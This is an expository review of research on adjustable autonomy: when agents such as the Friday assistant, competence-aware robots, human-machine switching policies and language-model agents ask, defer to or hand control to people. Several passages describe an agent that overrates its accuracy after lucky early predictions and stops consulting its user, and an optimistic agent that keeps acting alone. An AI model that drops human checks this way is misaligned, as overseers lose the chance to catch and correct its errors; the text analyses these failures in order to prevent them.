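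Some agents can check their decisions without asking anyone. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that may pay a fee to consult an expert. In one case, the agent always sees the true outcome but sees the expert's answer only if it has paid, so it can keep measuring its own errors while it works alone. Friday can do this to some extent. When a meeting goes ahead, Friday can see whether the user came, but if it cancels the meeting, it never finds out whether the user would have come.

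### An agent that stops asking stops learning

Suppose Friday can check its predictions only against the user's answers, and it estimates its accuracy as the share of its past predictions that were right. An agent with a true accuracy of 65% has a 12% chance of getting its first five predictions right. It would then rate its accuracy at 100%, conclude that it was better than the user, and never ask again. In an office with nine such assistants, we would expect about one to do this. If Friday underrates itself instead, it keeps asking, and the answers eventually correct the mistake.

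A more cautious estimate makes the trap much less likely. If Friday starts by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it needs at least 18 correct predictions in a row before it rates itself as highly as the user. An agent with 65% accuracy has about a one in 2,300 chance of such a start.

A good agent can become worse, for example because its user changed jobs, and caution at the start doesn't help with this. To notice the change, Friday has to keep asking occasionally even when it expects to gain nothing. Suppose it is right 98% of the time and asks a user at the desk about one meeting in 20. Each question lowers expected utility by about 3.1, or less than 0.2 per meeting on average. Over 250 meetings, Friday would ask about 12 times. If its accuracy had dropped to 65%, the user would disagree with it four or five times, compared with about once if nothing had changed.

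Users can also set rules that force Friday to ask, but they would have to know in advance where its judgement is poor.

### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes an agent that learns how much human involvement each situation requires. The agent has four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person performs the action. With verified autonomy, the agent needs approval before it acts. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can override it. With unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone.

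The model is an MDP in which the agent chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. The state includes the level of the previous action, because a person who is already supervising may react differently from one who has only just started paying attention. An autonomy profile lists the permitted levels for each state and action. A feedback profile gives the probability that the person will approve, reject or override an action, or do nothing. The agent doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it estimates them from experience.

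It then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the policy with the lowest expected cost, using only permitted levels and the current feedback profile. The cost includes the person's effort.
2. Carry out the task and record the person's reactions.
3. Update the feedback profile.
4. Sometimes try a level next to the current one, choosing levels with a low expected cost more often. If the autonomy profile doesn't permit that level, ask the person for permission first.

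Basich and colleagues call the last step gated exploration. It addresses the other side of the trap in the previous section, which is that an agent that always hands over control never learns that it could have managed alone.

A later article, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), shows how the feedback profile affects the choice by simulating a self-driving car on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Manual driving has a human cost of 10. Supervision costs 1, plus 10 if the person overrides the car. If q is the probability of an override, supervision costs 1 + 10q on average, so it is better than manual driving when q is below 0.9. The car's initial estimate of q is 0.5, which makes supervision worth trying. With an initial estimate of 0.95, the car would hand over control and collect no evidence about overrides unless it explored.

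The agent's competence in a state is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest expected cost if the agent knew the feedback probabilities exactly. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the agent. If a person wrongly distrusts a reliable agent and keeps overriding it, the agent's competence is low.

Basich and colleagues prove that gated exploration never takes the agent to a level the person wouldn't allow, if the agent starts with only levels the person would allow. They also prove that the agent converges to its competence in every state if the person's feedback follows a fixed distribution, permitted levels connect the starting level to the best one, and the agent keeps getting feedback on every action in every state.

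An efficient agent tends to break that last condition, because it learns to avoid most states. The 2020 experiments show this. In one of them, a simulated delivery robot repeated the same trip across a campus with crosswalks and doors, some of which it couldn't handle alone. The share of its actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
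|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot used the best level in almost all the states it could still reach, but in only about 90% of all states. When its trips started and ended in random places, it came close to 100% of all states, but needed about 450 episodes and 375 signals. In another experiment, a car received no more feedback once it had learned to pass an obstacle unsupervised, and the share of all states in which it used the best level stayed near 90%.

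These experiments used only simulated people, some of whom respond inconsistently in the later article. When the person gave the expected feedback only 80% of the time, the car needed roughly twice as many signals as with a more reliable person. In every case, it eventually used the best level in all the states it could reach. On a fixed route, fewer than 40 signals were enough to give it a clearly lower cost than a car that always drove under supervision. This comparison is fairly weak because the other car couldn't learn about the person.

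Real people may also react to things the model leaves out. If a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and its state doesn't distinguish the two kinds of door, a person's sensible approvals and rejections look random. Basich and colleagues let the agent search for a missing feature whenever it can't confidently predict the person's reaction. In simulation, the agent added only features that the simulated people used. Without the search, it handed over control in many states where it could have acted alone.

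Override records from two safety drivers in a real prototype car support the need for this. The two drivers reacted to different features, so one feedback profile would not have suited both. The article states that no feature's correlation with overrides exceeded 0.4 in magnitude, but its table includes one of −0.549. The conclusion that drivers differ doesn't depend on that claim.

Neither article models how long the person takes to respond. A designer can include an average waiting time in the cost of a level, but the agent can't stop waiting and act alone. Basich and colleagues leave uncertainty about the timing of feedback to future work.

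### Learning when to switch between human and machine

Competence-aware systems learn how a person reacts to the agent's actions. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, instead learn how well each of them performs when in control. At every step, a switching policy chooses who acts next, based on the state and on who acted last. It tries to minimize the sum over all steps of

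cost of the action in its state + cost of giving this agent control + cost of switching

The MDP has two layers. In the upper layer, the policy chooses the human or the machine, and whoever has control selects an action with some unknown probability. In the lower layer, that action changes the state of the world, also with an unknown probability. An ordinary MDP would combine both layers into a single transition. Keeping them separate lets the algorithm learn how actions change the world from every action, whether the human or the machine took it.

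Before each episode, the algorithm UCRL2-MC counts how often each agent chose each action in each state, and where each action led. It calculates the observed frequencies and builds confidence sets around them, which contain all the probabilities that are still plausible. Four times as many observations make these sets roughly half as wide. It then assumes the most favorable probabilities in the sets, finds the best switching policy by backward induction, follows it for one episode and updates the counts.

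This optimism makes the algorithm explore. If the human has rarely been in control in heavy traffic, the confidence set is wide and includes very good driving, so the algorithm gives the human control there. If the human then drives badly, the set shrinks and the algorithm stops giving them control in heavy traffic.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total extra expected cost compared with the best switching policy. With high probability, regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore about doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per step.

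For a single team, their bound is no better than that of the standard algorithm UCRL2, which uses one layer. It is better with several teams, because they can share what they learn about the environment while each learns about its own human. Their driving simulation has about 1,900 states, three actions and two agents. For a problem of that size, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is about a quarter higher than the standard one for a single team and less than half as high for ten teams.

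The simulated car drives along three lanes for ten steps, with a penalty of 2 for hitting grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The machine learned to drive on empty roads. The simulated human sees each lane's penalty with random error, and drives better than the machine in heavy traffic but worse on empty roads. Over 20,000 episodes with one team, the algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and the human in heavy traffic, and performed about as well as UCRL2. With ten teams and 5,000 episodes, it had much lower regret than UCRL2, as the bounds suggest.

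An office produces much less data. The Electric Elves group had about 100 meetings a month, so it would have needed almost 17 years to collect 20,000, and its meeting MDP had more states than the one for this road. The Fridays could have shared data on how meetings run and learned only each user's habits separately, but they would still have needed reasonable starting estimates.

The model also assumes that whoever receives control acts immediately, and that people behave the same way no matter how often control switches. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails.

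Optimism could even make Friday's problem worse. In the driving simulation, the algorithm sees the action and its result whoever is in control. But if Friday learns about its mistakes only by asking, it gets no evidence from acting alone, and the confidence set around its accuracy never shrinks. An optimistic Friday would then keep assuming it was excellent and keep acting alone. To avoid this, it would need a cautious estimate of its accuracy or a rule that makes it ask from time to time.

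### Language-model agents that ask or act

When an instruction is ambiguous, an agent built on a language model faces a similar choice between asking the user for clarification and acting on its best guess. *Value of Information* (2026) treats this as a sequential decision in which the user's goal is hidden. After each answer, the agent either asks another question or commits to an action. It tries to maximize the utility of the action minus a penalty for the user's time and effort.

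*CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that receive spoken or written instructions. The robot has a table with the cost of each decision for each type of instruction. In the basic version, the costs of asking in this table are fixed, much like the utilities in LookOut. *CATWAY* also derives what asking should cost, which is the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision the robot makes after hearing the answer. A question costs 1, so if the later decision has an expected cost of 2, asking costs 3. The derivation requires the robot's probabilities to be correct, so an overconfident language model will ask too rarely even with the right costs.

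In both models, a question always gets an answer. In the running example, an answer from the user raises decision quality from 15 to 45, so an agent that counted on an answer would ask whenever the communication cost was below 30. But on the handheld, where replies are slow and the wait cost grows, asking gains only 11.4 even with the best timeout. If the communication cost were 20, that agent would ask when it should act.

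*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is closer to the office problem. A language model answers a stream of queries and can pass any of them to human experts, who have a queue. Its MDP's state contains the queue length and the model's confidence in its current answer. Deferring a query has an immediate review cost and also lengthens the queue, which raises the cost of deferring later queries. The best policy is to defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the sum of these two costs.

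Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for an error is 100, and that the penalty for deferring is 5 when the queue is short and 20 when it is long. The agent should then defer an answer that has a 90% chance of being right only when the queue is short. The model accounts for slow experts through congestion, but in each round the agent can only accept its own answer or defer, so it can't take back a query from an expert who hasn't responded. The agent must also learn its accuracy at each confidence level while it works, and a query in a long queue takes longer to provide evidence.

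Timing matters more when actions are irreversible. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated decisions about whether to defer as an optimal stopping problem. If the agent continues without deferring, it may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take a step that it can't undo. In Friday's case, by contrast, the harm comes from the wait itself.

Language models can also estimate how long to wait. In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents started jobs on a simulated computer cluster and predicted how long to pause before checking the results. The agents used general knowledge about such jobs and examples from earlier attempts. She and colleagues report that the agents learned to make fewer unnecessary checks and waste less time. A similar agent could probably make a reasonable first guess about how soon a user will reply, before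 it has any records of that user. But checking a computer job again does little harm, whereas reminding a user interrupts them again.
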